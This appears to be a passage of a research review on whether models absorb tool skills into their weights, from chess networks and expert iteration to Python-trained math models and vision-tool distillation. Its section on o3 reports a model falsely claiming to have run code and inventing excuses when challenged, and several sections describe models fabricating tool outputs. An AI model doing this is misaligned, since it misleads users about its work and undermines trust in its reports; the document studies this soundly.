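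They also found an attention head that often carries information from that square back to the square where the first move lands. Removing this connection, one of about 1.5 million attention values, did similar damage in more than 10% of the puzzles. A simple classifier could read the destination of the player's second move from the network's internal states with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy.

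This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them, at least in hard puzzles, but weaker evidence that it searches, which involves comparing alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the same network considers more than one line, and traces of moves as far ahead as the player's fourth, though traces of the fourth were faint. The results varied greatly with the type of position.

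The network can find the right move by looking ahead and still play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move each layer of the network would choose. In 8,648 hard puzzles, an intermediate layer had the solution but the final output was a different move, usually a quieter one. The signs of look-ahead were still present. When they adjusted the network's internal states to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

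The original search, rerun on these positions, put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the training target was not at fault. The network's weights therefore contain some tactical ability that its play does not show, and a test of tool-free accuracy would miss it.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe an error by a newer Leela network in a position where White can checkmate immediately with the queen. The network gave the checkmate a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They trace the error to the network giving too much weight to defence. Any search that looked one move ahead would find the mate. The network seems to combine some look-ahead with learned preferences rather than run a small version of Stockfish's procedure.

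### Search outside the model and search written out by it

If a network's layers can do only a little search, more can be done outside the network or in the text it writes. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) tried both in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, using a 2.7-billion-parameter model. The model has a language model's architecture but was trained only on board games, and Stockfish again supplied the chess scores. It also learned to write out the position that follows a move, so it can explore a game without consulting a chess program.

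In the external version, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search. It repeatedly picks a promising line, has the model evaluate the position at the end, and uses that evaluation to decide where to search next. Without search, the model was rated 2923, about the same as the Ruoss network's 2926 on this scale. It reached 2988 with 100 simulated lines per move and 3209 with 2,000. These searches did not use Stockfish. The 286-point gain came from running the same weights many more times and from the program keeping track of the results.

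For the internal version, the researchers trained the model further on search trees written out as text. Given a depth and a breadth, the model lists its best moves, writes the positions they lead to, scores the replies, and chooses a move by minimax. In one example, it first favoured a losing move, then found the only winning one after writing out its top three moves and their consequences. Its trees had the requested shape 99.6% of the time, and its rating rose with the number of tokens it wrote.

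The two versions are hard to compare because the researchers stopped the internal-search games once one side had a decisive advantage. But the internal version moves more of the tool into the weights, because the model has learned the search procedure as well as the scores, though it still needs room to write out the steps.

### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

A network that imitates Stockfish is unlikely to become much better than Stockfish. Expert iteration, the method of *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), avoids this limit by using the network to guide the search. The search plays better than the network alone, so the network can improve by training on the moves the search chooses. The improved network then guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

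AlphaZero applied this to chess, starting from a network with random weights. The network has two outputs: a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. Tree search uses the first to decide which moves to explore and the second to judge the positions it reaches. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 40%, but 420 of the search's 600 visits go to that move because it leads to good positions. The training target for the move is then 70%. The second output is trained on the game's actual result, which is determined by the rules of chess.

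The tool gap can stay wide while the network learns what the search finds. In the tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero's network was rated 1992 when it only compared the positions after each legal move, and 2470 with 400 search simulations. For Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor, the figures were 2418 and 2858. Leela's network alone came close to AlphaZero with search, but search still added 440 points to Leela's rating. The two systems differ in size and training, so these figures don't track one network over time, but they are consistent with how the method works, since a better network also makes the search better.

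Search results are also imperfect training data for a network that will play without search. Miłosz and colleagues point out that visit counts only roughly indicate the best move for such a network, and that the training games include positions it would rarely reach by itself. They had a Leela network play itself without search and rewarded it for winning. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed level or improved slightly. A copy trained only on puzzles made the largest tactical gains but lost about 260 rating points, which is another reason not to equate puzzle scores with playing strength.

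### Iterated distillation and amplification

Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification extends the same cycle to tasks that have no rules or final score. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presents it as a way to train models on problems too complicated for a person to judge directly. In the amplification step, which replaces the tree search, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has the current model answer those, and combines the answers. Distillation then trains the model to give the combined answer directly.

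*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person who answers questions with the help of model M. Each round trains a new model to imitate Amp(M), and that model then helps the person in the next round. To multiply 47 by 86, the person might ask the model for 47 × 80 and 47 × 6 and add the results. Once the model can give the answer, 4042, in one step, the person can ask it for products like this one when multiplying longer numbers.

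Christiano and colleagues describe iterated amplification as closely related to expert iteration, except that it uses no external reward. AlphaZero can overrate a bad move for a while, but losing games eventually corrects the error. In iterated amplification, a mistake that the person doesn't notice becomes part of the next model's training data, and the next round builds on it. The method worked in their experiments on algorithmic tasks, where correct answers are easy to define. For open-ended questions, it depends on whether people can split problems into parts they can check, and whether each round of distillation keeps most of what the amplified system could do.

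## Mathematics models trained with a Python interpreter

Unlike the chess networks, which learned from Stockfish's scores but never learned to call Stockfish, a language model trained on Python traces also learns to write the tool calls. It may keep writing them when no interpreter is available. Cheng and colleagues measured how much damage this can do, and how far more training repairs it, in two of Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters.

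### Imitating a teacher that uses Python

At first, the two models averaged 0.07 Python calls or fewer per attempt on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 hard competition problems. Cheng and colleagues therefore began with distillation from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. They preferred it to MiniMax-M2.7, which was almost equally accurate, because it writes short snippets, averaging 137 tokens, that reuse variables from earlier calls. MiniMax-M2.7 writes programs more than twice as long and tends to redefine everything in each call. In a trial with 16,000 traces from each teacher, GPT-OSS-120B's student made 29.3 calls per problem and MiniMax-M2.7's student made 1.2. GPT-OSS-120B's student was also more accurate, and its responses were little more than half as long.

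The choice of problems also mattered. The teacher attempted each problem several times with Python and several times without, and the researchers kept those where Python helped substantially. A 4-billion-parameter student trained on these problems scored 75.0% with Python on the 2025 Harvard–MIT competition (HMMT), compared with 69.6% for a student trained on randomly chosen problems. This is a sensible way to teach tool use, but it also means that the student trained mainly on problems where the teacher does worse without the tool.

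The effect on tool-free accuracy was severe. These are the smaller model's scores on BeyondAIME before and after imitation:

| | With Python | Without Python | Tool gap | Tool-free answers cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3% | 54.3% | −4.0 | 0% |
| Trained on Python traces only | 53.5% | 34.1% | +19.4 | 44% |
| Trained on Python and text-only traces | 53.0% | 49.0% | +4.0 | 19% |

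Training on Python traces alone widened the tool gap by 23.4 points, mostly because accuracy without Python fell by 20.2 points. Accuracy with Python rose by only 3.2 points, and even with Python, the student did slightly worse than the untrained model had done without it.

Many of the lost points came from answers that were cut off at the limit of about 82,000 tokens, which 44% of the student's tool-free answers reached. If all of those counted as wrong, the student was right in about 61% of the answers it finished. That is above the original 54.3%, although the finished answers were probably on easier problems. The figures therefore suggest that the student had forgotten less than the fall to 34.1% implies, but they don't show that it had become better at mathematics.

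Mixing text-only solutions into the training data recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy and barely reduced accuracy when Python was available. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the text-only solutions preserve a way of reasoning that does not depend on code. Another approach is to rewrite the tool traces as prose before training, so the student model has no tool calls to imitate.

### Programs with invented outputs

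One failed answer shows how the student went wrong. The problem concerns sums of 7,263 terms, each a power of two with a plus or minus sign. The task is to find the smallest positive integer that no such sum can equal, and then its remainder when divided by 29. The student sensibly started with smaller cases, and wrote a Python program to check whether four terms can add up to 31.

There was no interpreter, so the student wrote the output too. It listed the numbers from 0 to 30, followed by "False", and concluded that 31 was impossible. But 16 + 8 + 8 − 1 = 31. It then made up a similar result for five terms and 63, which is also wrong. It treated the two results as confirmation that the smallest impossible number for k terms is 2^(k+1) − 1. The correct formula is (2^(2k+1) + 1)/3, which gives 171 for four terms. After several more rounds of this, the student repeated nearly identical lines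 of code more than 1,500 times until it ran out of tokens.

The program could not have printed the invented list, which runs from 0 to 30, because the code excluded zero and selected only the ten largest numbers. The student had learned that a list and a verdict typically follow code like this, but it did not compute what this code would print.

Without an interpreter, the model probably writes the output itself because output follows code throughout its training traces. Nothing pauses generation after a call to insert the real result, so the model continues with the kind of text that usually comes next. Masking observations during training would not prevent this, and would leave the model with no practice in predicting them correctly.

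A model can also imitate the form of tool use when the tool is present. In another of the paper's examples, an early student with a working interpreter had to count the regions into which ten planes divide space. After some reasonable calls, it received an error message that the tool it had called did not exist. It imported a software library again, repeated the failed call, and received the same error, continuing this way for more than 80 calls. It then listed combinations of planes until it reached the token limit.

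Cheng and colleagues describe imitation as passing through three stages, which they call "form", "substance" and "noise". In the larger model, the number of tool calls rose sharply at the start of training while accuracy fell. Later the number levelled off and accuracy recovered, as more of the calls produced something useful. With more training, the student model began to copy incidental features of the teacher's traces, such as their length.

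They started reinforcement learning from checkpoints taken after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the data to see which stage was the best preparation. Training collapsed from the first and last checkpoints. The last had been more accurate on single attempts than the middle one, so accuracy alone was a poor guide to whether further training could build on what the student had learned.

### What remained after reinforcement learning

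The reinforcement learning used 4,325 difficult problems, mostly at olympiad level, and rewarded only correct final answers. Cheng and colleagues then tested the finished models, which they call TRICE, on five sets of competition problems, making eight attempts at each problem. All scores are percentages.

| | 4B before | 4B after, no Python | 4B after, Python | 30B before | 30B after, no Python | 30B after, Python |
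|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 82.5 | 79.2 | 96.7 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 99.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 86.7 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 92.5 |
| BeyondAIME | 54.3 | 58.5 | 71.3 | 65.9 | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 57.0 | 61.0 | 68.9 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 80.3 |
| APEX 2025 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| Published average | 58.2 | 61.7 | 72.2 | 67.1 | 72.8 | 81.9 |

The "before" scores were measured without tools. With them as the baseline, the smaller model's retained share is (61.7 − 58.2) / (72.2 − 58.2), or 25%, and the larger model's is 5.7 / 14.8, or 38.5%. These shares use the published averages, which are higher than the plain means of the five test scores. With plain means, the shares fall to about 14% and 24%.

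The share of the gain kept without Python also varies from test to test. On IMOAnswerBench, the larger model kept about 44%. On APEX, a collection of olympiad problems that most open models cannot solve, it kept none of its gain, solving 16.7% of the problems with Python and none without. On AIME 2025, the smaller model gained 14.2 points with Python and lost 3.3 without it. That loss amounts to eight of 240 attempts on only 30 problems and could easily be chance.

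The experiment has no control run, so even the lower shares are not estimates of internalization. The models also had plenty of direct practice at working without Python. Each of the 4,325 problems appeared in two versions, one with the interpreter and one for text-only reasoning, and correct answers to either version earned rewards. The imitation stage had also included text-only solutions. This design suited the researchers' goal of adding tool use without weakening the models' other reasoning, but it means that text-only practice could explain the tool-free gain of 3.5 or 5.7 points.

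A suitable control would be a model trained with additional text-only attempts at the same problems in place of the Python attempts. It might even do better than the tool-trained model, since all its training would be on the skill the test measures.

What the weights could have absorbed depends on what Python contributed. Cheng and colleagues had another model classify the larger model's successful solutions by their main use of code. Exploring small cases and searching through candidates were more common than exact arithmetic. One example is to count the different necklaces that can be made from 16 red and blue beads without three neighbouring beads of the same colour, where rotating or flipping a necklace doesn't make a new one. The standard method, Burnside's lemma, is to count the arrangements that each of the 32 rotations and reflections leaves unchanged, then average those counts.

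The original 30-billion-parameter model set up this calculation in prose and got 75.625, which cannot be right because the number of necklaces must be a whole number. It then wrote one program, which repeated the same mistakes and rounded the result down to 75. The trained model used Python to check all 65,536 ways to colour the beads and found 2,206 that obeyed the rule. It then counted the arrangements that each kind of reflection leaves unchanged and reached the correct answer, (2,272 + 544) / 32 = 88.

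Both versions had learned the lemma, so Python's contribution here was reliable counting. A model without Python cannot write out 65,536 colourings in 82,000 tokens. It could instead get 2,206 from a short recurrence, which the trained model later used as a check. If training with Python improves tool-free work on problems like this, it may be because the model learns to look for such shortcuts. The published scores don't show whether that happened.

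Training a model with tools can leave its ability without them almost unchanged. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) introduces a reinforcement-learning method that separately credits a model's decision to call a tool and its use of the result. Without tools, the trained models were indistinguishable from their starting checkpoints on standard benchmarks. The paper reasonably presents this as evidence that its method does not create dependence on tools, but it is equally evidence that the skills the tools supplied did not carry over to those benchmarks.

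### o3's claims to have run code

In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code, although the version it tested had no code tool. The model also defended the claim when the user questioned it. Transluce's researchers first questioned o3 themselves, then had another language model hold many more conversations with it and used software to search the transcripts for patterns. In one conversation, o3 gave a large number and said a program had confirmed that it was prime. When the user pointed out that it was not, o3 blamed a copying mistake. In another, it claimed to have run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

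Transluce also found such claims to be more common in OpenAI's reasoning models than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It proposed several causes. Some apply to any language model, such as a tendency to produce plausible text or to agree with the user. Others concern how developers train reasoning models. Rewarding only correct final answers may encourage a model to guess rather than admit that it cannot do something. Writing out an imaginary program run may also help with some training problems, in which case training would reinforce it. A model that learned with a code tool may behave the same way when the tool is missing. Transluce also noted that o3's private reasoning was removed between turns, so o3 had no record of how it had found a number when a user asked. That could explain the excuses, though not the original claims.

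These were hypotheses, since Transluce could not inspect o3's training. The Qwen3 experiment shows that what one of them describes can happen, because its researchers knew the student had trained on Python traces and then worked without Python. It doesn't establish that o3's inventions had the same origin.

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, later tested whether training a model to reason makes it invent more tool use. They gave the model 296 information-bound requests, such as a request for the current time in a named village. Each required a particular tool, but the model had no tools. Another language model judged whether each response invented a tool or a result.

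Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model without special reasoning training, invented tool use in 34.8% of its responses. The rate rose to 90.2% after reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks that required the model to reason before each call. A second copy, trained with the same data and rewards but without the reasoning step, reached only 41.4%. Yin and colleagues conclude that the rise is more closely linked to reasoning than to reinforcement learning itself. However, the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning, because the copy that reasoned also learned much more. Its score on the training task rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other copy's rose only to 0.28.

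Reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics without tools also raised the rate of invented tool use, as did distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs invented tool use in 74.3% of responses. Training on tool traces is therefore not the only cause. Reasoning models do not always behave this way, however. Qwen3-8B invented tool use in 4.1% of responses with its reasoning mode off and 5.4% with it on, far below either figure for the older model.

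### Rewarding fewer tool calls

If training with a tool makes a model depend on it, developers could discourage calls that the model does not need. Fang and Sun (2026) did this in *AdaTIR* with Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, which learned to use Python first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Their method lowers the reward for tool calls on easy problems but not on hard ones.

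A correct answer to an easy problem incurs a penalty of

λ × sin(π/2 × N/4),

where N is the number of calls, 4 is the maximum allowed, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The first call costs 38% of the maximum penalty, the second adds 32%, the third 22% and the fourth only 8%. The rule therefore puts the most pressure on the decision to use Python at all. Wrong answers incur no penalty, so the model cannot gain by giving up early.

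A problem counts as "easy" if as few as four of the model's 16 attempts succeed. Those attempts can use Python, so a problem may qualify only because the model had Python. The penalty then discourages the model from using the tool it used to solve the problem.

Subtracting the penalty directly from the reward can make GRPO discourage correct answers. If all 16 attempts are correct, their rewards differ only because of the number of calls, so those with more calls get a negative advantage, as mistakes would. Fang and Sun therefore calculate one advantage for correctness and another for making few calls, and cap the second at slightly less than the size of the first. If eight of the 16 attempts succeed, a correct one starts with an advantage of about 1. Heavy use of Python can reduce this to about 0.11 but cannot make it negative. If all 16 succeed, the cap is close to zero, and the number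 of calls has very little influence.

The method reduced the number of calls. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the 7-billion-parameter model made 0.02 calls per problem, compared with 0.83 for a model trained with Python but without the penalty. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 92.8% against 91.0%. On AIME 2024, calls fell from 2.02 to 1.45 per problem while accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. On another competition, AMC 2023, accuracy fell by 2.4 points. When the researchers refused every tool call on AIME 2024, the model trained with the penalty was 4.8 points more accurate than the comparison model. They describe this as successful "reasoning internalization".

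The fall in interpreter calls is weak evidence that the skill has entered the model's weights. In one of the paper's examples, a candle melts by 2 centimetres an hour for four hours. The comparison model works out the answer, 8, in prose and then runs a program to multiply 4 by 2. The model trained with the penalty gives the same answer without running the program. It has dropped a redundant check without getting better at arithmetic.

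How often a model calls a tool is a poor guide to whether it needs to. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) divided GSM8K problems into those that a model solved without tools in at least half of its attempts and those that it did not. Six models from leading developers averaged 0.53 calls on the problems they could usually solve and 0.58 on the others. For four models trained by reinforcement learning to use Python, the averages were 1.42 and 1.57. If calls hardly depend on ability, a fall in calls need not mean that ability has risen. In the same study, adding economical tool use to the training reward cut calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter model, with no change in accuracy.

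The test in which the researchers refused every call is more informative, because it measures tool-free accuracy directly. But the comparison model had also trained with Python, and nothing had discouraged it from relying on the tool. When it tried to run a program, it received a message that the call budget was exhausted and that it should continue reasoning. It had also learned to keep its responses within the training limit of 4,096 tokens, and refused programs could quickly use up that space. The model trained with the penalty may have scored higher because it wasted less of its response on refused programs. The researchers ran no text-only control to separate this from a real gain in mathematical skill. The difference of 4.8 points is also small, at about 23 of 480 attempts on only 30 problems.

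The penalty also sometimes suppressed useful Python calls. Fang and Sun sorted both models' errors by cause, excluding problems that were beyond the models' abilities. On GSM8K, failures to use Python where it would have helped made up 32.8% of the comparison model's errors and 91.6% of the errors of the model trained with the penalty. Fang and Sun take this as a sign that most of the reasoning has moved into the model, which sometimes overestimates what it can do.

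For example, in one AIME problem, two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a pile, and whoever takes the last token wins. The problem asks how many starting piles of up to 2,024 tokens let the second player force a win. The model worked through small piles in prose and wrongly decided that a player facing three tokens loses. That player can win by taking one, which leaves the opponent in a losing position with two. The model answered 1,620, but the correct answer is 809, which a few lines of Python would have computed.

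The penalty had much less effect when the tool was a search engine, reducing searches only from 1.00 to 0.95 per question on a set of factual questions. This may be partly because the model needed information it did not have, although Fang and Sun also stopped that training early to avoid a collapse. A penalty on calls can be part of a larger method, as in the vision models of Cui and colleagues, but by itself it teaches a model when to avoid a tool, not how to do the tool's work.

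### Withdrawing a calculator during training

A student project at Stanford University did include a control run, though on a very small scale. The task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The students first trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on traces from a larger model that often used a calculator. They then trained three copies with reinforcement learning: one with the calculator throughout, one without it, and one whose access declined gradually and ended two-thirds of the way through training.

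The copy that always had the calculator solved 54.3% of the test problems with it and 3.6% without it. About two-thirds of its attempts without the calculator still contained calculator calls. In one, it wrote the right value and then repeated the call until it ran out of tokens, never giving an answer. The copy that gradually lost the calculator solved 36.8% of the problems without it, the same as the control that had trained without a calculator. Its training reward kept rising after the calculator was gone, which the students interpreted as internalization. But reinforcement learning without a tool can also raise the reward, and the equal final scores show no extra benefit from the calculator.

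The harm depended on how often the model called the calculator to begin with. When the students repeated the experiment with a model that seldom used it, the copy that always had access scored 57.9% without the calculator, and the control scored 55.1%. With only 50 test problems and one training run per copy, that difference could easily be due to chance.

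## Tool traces rewritten as tool-free reasoning

A model that imitates Python traces may invent outputs when it has no interpreter. Several research groups have tried to avoid this by removing the tool calls from the training text. They have a model solve many problems with tools and keep the attempts that reach the right answer. A language model then rewrites each call and its result as ordinary reasoning, and a student model trains on the rewritten text.

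A rewritten trace can include the steps that lead to a tool's result or just state the result. A calculator call that multiplies 47 by 86 could become "47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, so the product is 4,042", or only "the product is 4,042". Neither version mentions a calculator, but only the longer one gives the student model steps it can use on other numbers.

### Programs that answer questions about pictures

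*Visual Program Distillation* (Hu, Stretcu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of the method. To count the yellow buses in a photograph, for example, a language model wrote a short program that called an object detector to find the buses, checked each one's colour and counted the yellow ones. The model wrote five programs for each question, and the researchers ran them all and kept one whose output matched the human answer. The model then rewrote the record of that run as prose, guided by 20 handwritten examples. If all five programs failed, the student model trained on the answer alone.

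As a control, Hu and colleagues trained another copy of each student on the same images, questions and answers, for the same number of steps, but without the rewritten reasoning. For the larger student, with 55 billion parameters, adding the reasoning raised accuracy from 63.3% to 64.9% on GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations, and from 75.4% to 76.6% on difficult counting questions. These gains are small, but longer answers cannot explain them, because both copies had to reply with a word or short phrase. On a collection of hateful and harmless memes, adding the reasoning raised accuracy from 77.6%, with training on answers alone, to 80.8%.

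The student was also much more accurate than the programs it had learned from, so a retained share would mean little here. Hu and colleagues note that they could use the human answers to discard bad programs during training, which is impossible on new questions. One of the programs' tools was also PaLI-X, the vision model on which the larger student was built. Some of the tool results were therefore information that the student's base model could already extract from the image, and the rewritten text mainly showed how to combine them.

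### Algebra calls turned into derivations

*Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to mathematics. It used functions from SymPy, a Python library for exact algebra, as the tools. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini was used in four roles. The solver planned a solution and called the functions. The translator received each call without its result and worked out the same subproblem without the tool. The judge checked the translator's answer against SymPy's, and the rephraser merged everything into one solution that never mentions code.

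One of their problems asks how many circles of radius 3 can touch both of two circles of radius 1, which also touch each other. If the small circles have their centres at (0, 0) and (2, 0), a large circle that touches both from outside has its centre 4 units from each. The solver therefore asked SymPy for the solutions of

x² + y² = 16 and (x − 2)² + y² = 16.

SymPy returned the solutions (1, √15) and (1, −√15) without any working, and the translator supplied the steps. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 4x − 4 = 0, so x = 1. Substituting this into the first equation gives y² = 15, so y = ±√15. The text used to train the student model therefore includes a method for solving such pairs of equations.

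When the translator failed even after several attempts, Huang and colleagues kept the bare call and its result, because a trace could contain up to 15 calls and discarding every trace with a failed translation would have left too little data. With only the bare call to work from, the rephraser may write that solving the two equations gives x = 1 and y = ±√15. That is correct, but it doesn't show the student how to find the solution. Translations failed most often for functions that solve inequalities and systems of equations, where the working would be most useful, and rarely or never for simpler jobs such as finding the degree of a polynomial.

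Even a successful translation contains only what GPT-4.1-mini could work out without a tool. SymPy confirmed the answer and kept the rest of the solution on track, so the student was learning mainly from a stronger language model whose work a tool had checked.

The solver answered about 46% of 25,000 problems correctly, which left 11,600 traces. The student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model already specialized in mathematics. Its tool-free scores, in percent, were as follows.

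| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 7.8 | 10.0 | +2.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 41.2 | 43.1 | +1.9 |
| AMC | 51.2 | 52.4 | +1.2 |
| MATH500 | 82.4 | 78.2 | −4.2 |
| GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.1 | −4.4 |

Huang and colleagues describe the improvements on the three competition tests as clear gains, but the evidence for the losses is stronger. The AIME set has 30 problems, so the 2.2-point gain is less than one problem. On MATH500, the student solved 21 fewer of the 500 problems. The researchers also trained no control student on GPT-4.1-mini's ordinary text solutions and did not report the student's accuracy with SymPy, so the retained share cannot be calculated.

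They attribute the losses to overcomplicated reasoning on easy problems. In their example, the student must add the weights of five animals and a container. It defines a variable for each animal and reaches 270 pounds instead of 260. But the error came from misreading the problem, not from the extra variables. The student took the snake to be 20 pounds heavier than the bird, when the frog was. It also wrote "disgosition" for "beetle". Fine-tuning may have damaged the student more generally.

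### Four vision tools and two training views

The largest tool-free gains come from Zhou and colleagues' SpatialCLI, which was inspired by *Visual Program Distillation*. Its four tools draw boxes around named objects, trace the objects' outlines, estimate the distance in metres to chosen points, and report which way an object faces or how the camera moved between two pictures. All four are neural networks that work from the same pictures as the student. The depth network shrinks each picture to 504 pixels, so it probably does not rely on fine detail that the student never receives. The questions are therefore largely computation-bound, and a network's weights can hold the skills.

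The student first imitated about 2,000 tool traces from a model with 397 billion parameters, then trained by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 tasks with the tools. It then produced about 42,000 successful traces, and the researchers made two training examples from each. The tool-free example contains the question, the rewritten reasoning and the answer. The tool-use example keeps the original calls, with the tools' results masked. The student trained on both together, with half as much weight on the tool-use examples.

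The 397-billion-parameter model rewrote each trace in two steps. After each tool call, it noted what the result added, without seeing the correct answer. It was then given the correct answer and merged the notes into a single explanation. It was told not to add facts that were not in the notes, but a model that knows the answer can still leave out doubts or arrange ambiguous evidence to fit. The student may therefore learn from tidier arguments than the traces support. Even so, the student's tool-free score on the researchers' own benchmark was higher with the two-step method, at 72.7%, than when the model rewrote each trace in one pass, at 64.5%.

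These are the results for the student with 8 billion parameters. The retained shares use the starting model without tools as the baseline.

| | Before | After, no tools | After, tools | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindCube | 29.3 | 73.8 | 84.6 | 80% |
| SpatialCLI-Bench | 35.3 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 67% |
| BOPASK, planning a path | 25.8 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 98% |
| BOPASK, rearranging objects | 13.3 | 52.3 | 48.5 | 111% |
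| DA-2K, comparing depths | 68.1 | 80.8 | 91.8 | 54% |
| MMSI, camera motion | 27.0 | 35.1 | 39.2 | 66% |
| MMSI, camera positions | 25.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 | 23% |

The three highest shares are on tests whose training sets supplied 30,000 of the 37,000 training tasks. Zhou and colleagues report that no training text or image overlaps with the tests, but the student had practised the same kinds of question. On rearranging objects, it did better without the tools than with them, so much of its gain on that test is probably ordinary learning.

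SpatialCLI-Bench, the researchers' own benchmark, may also favour the student. The researchers used the four tools to gather evidence for its questions and answers, then kept the questions whose answers human experts agreed with. A student that has learned to imitate the tools' estimates should do well on these questions.

Camera questions are a harder test because none of the training sets matches them as closely. Without tools, the student gained 8.1 points on camera motion, or six questions if the test has 74, as its published scores imply. On camera positions, the tools added far more to the score than the student retained without them. A larger student, with 27 billion parameters, gained only 1.4 and 2.1 points on the two tests without tools, compared with 12.2 and 12.9 with them. This may be partly because the rewritten text gives the direction in which the camera moved but doesn't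 explain how to work it out. The text doesn't explain its depth estimates either, but estimating depth takes only one picture, whereas judging camera movement requires matching objects across two.

In one example, the student had to decide whether a bottle or a ball was closer to the camera. With tools, it received distances of 0.351 and 0.637 metres. Without them, it wrote that "depth measurements" showed 0.362 and 0.615 metres. The student had measured nothing, so this resembles the invented Python outputs in the previous section, but these numbers were within 4% of the tool's.

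Zhou and colleagues tested this ability by having the student predict the tools' outputs on 1,000 new examples. Its average score rose from 45.6 to 61.6 out of 100 during the final training stage, while its tool-free score on SpatialCLI-Bench rose from 40.1% to 74.0%. Some of the improvement in prediction may come from better formatting, since unreadable predictions scored zero. Still, the prediction test is more direct evidence than a benchmark score that the tools' skills had moved into the weights.

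### Training on the same tasks without tool evidence

Zhou and colleagues also trained several versions of the 8-billion-parameter model without evidence from the tools. The table shows the most useful comparisons on SpatialCLI-Bench.

| Training | No tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 66.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without tools | 52.7 | 68.2 |
| Final answers only | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning without tools | 51.6 | 48.1 |
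| Imitation and reinforcement learning with tools | 40.1 | 91.3 |
| Tool-use view only | 42.2 | 89.0 |
| Tool-free view only | 71.1 | 62.6 |
| Both views | 72.7 | 91.3 |

The best controls reached 52.7% without tools, 20 points below the final student. With 52.7% as the baseline, the retained share is (72.7 − 52.7) / (91.3 − 52.7), or 52%, down from 67%. The 20-point difference is still a large gain that practice on the tasks alone did not produce.

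After imitation and reinforcement learning with tools, the student scored only 40.1% without them, 11.5 points lower than the version that went through the same two stages without tools. Nearly all of the tool-free improvement came from training on the rewritten text rather than the tool-use view, although both used the same successful traces.

The controls do not show how much of the improvement came from the tools. The final student had gone through three stages of training and 42,000 rewritten traces, whereas reinforcement learning used about 10,000 tasks. The rewriting model was also about 50 times larger than the student and could see the pictures, so it may have passed on some of its own ability despite its instructions. A closer control would have the same large model explain the correct answers from the pictures alone, in the same concise style. One control did train on reasoning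 without tool evidence and scored 45.0%, but its answers averaged 5,646 tokens, compared with 274 for the final student, so the two differed in length as well as evidence.

Training on the tool-free view alone made the student's tool use erratic, and the student scored 8.5 points lower with tools than without them. When Zhou and colleagues removed the usual ten-call limit and averaged over all their tests, this student used tools on only 40% of questions but made about 51 calls on each. The student trained on both views used tools on 82% of questions and made fewer than two calls on each. A low score with tools can therefore mean a model has forgotten how to use them, even though its tool-free ability has improved.

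### Traces that lack the reasoning

Rewriting a tool trace cannot recover reasoning that the model skipped because it had the tool. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, found signs that models with Python reason less, which they call "Tool-Induced Myopia". For example, a model might try many inputs to an expression and present the smallest result as the minimum without proving that no smaller value exists.

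The researchers collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient, and tested seven commercial models on 1,000 of them, with and without Python. Python raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. The researchers then compared the written solutions to problems the models had answered correctly. Solutions written with Python omitted an average of 48.8% of the steps in a reference solution, compared with 46.2% for those written without it. A separate model that scores individual steps gave the solutions written with Python 71.1% and those written without it 76.7%. When GPT-5 judged pairs of solutions, it preferred the one written without Python 52.4% of the time.

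These average differences are modest and do not hold for every model. GPT-5 preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions with Python in 58.6% of pairs, and slightly preferred o4-mini's, although o4-mini had the largest gain in accuracy, 19.3 points. The count of missing steps also penalizes valid solutions that may take a different route from the reference. The gap between the two kinds of solution grew as models made more calls, but problems that need many calls may differ from the rest. The researchers examined solutions that their measures had flagged as high-risk and found the fault in about 55% of them.

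Even a modest effect matters for rewriting, because the usual filter keeps any trace with a correct final answer. In the previous section's necklace problem, for example, a rewriter can state that 2,206 colourings obey the rule, but it would need a shortcut that Python's search did not use to derive that number in prose. The translator in Huang and colleagues' system attempts this kind of derivation, but its task is easier because SymPy's functions mostly correspond to methods that people use by hand.

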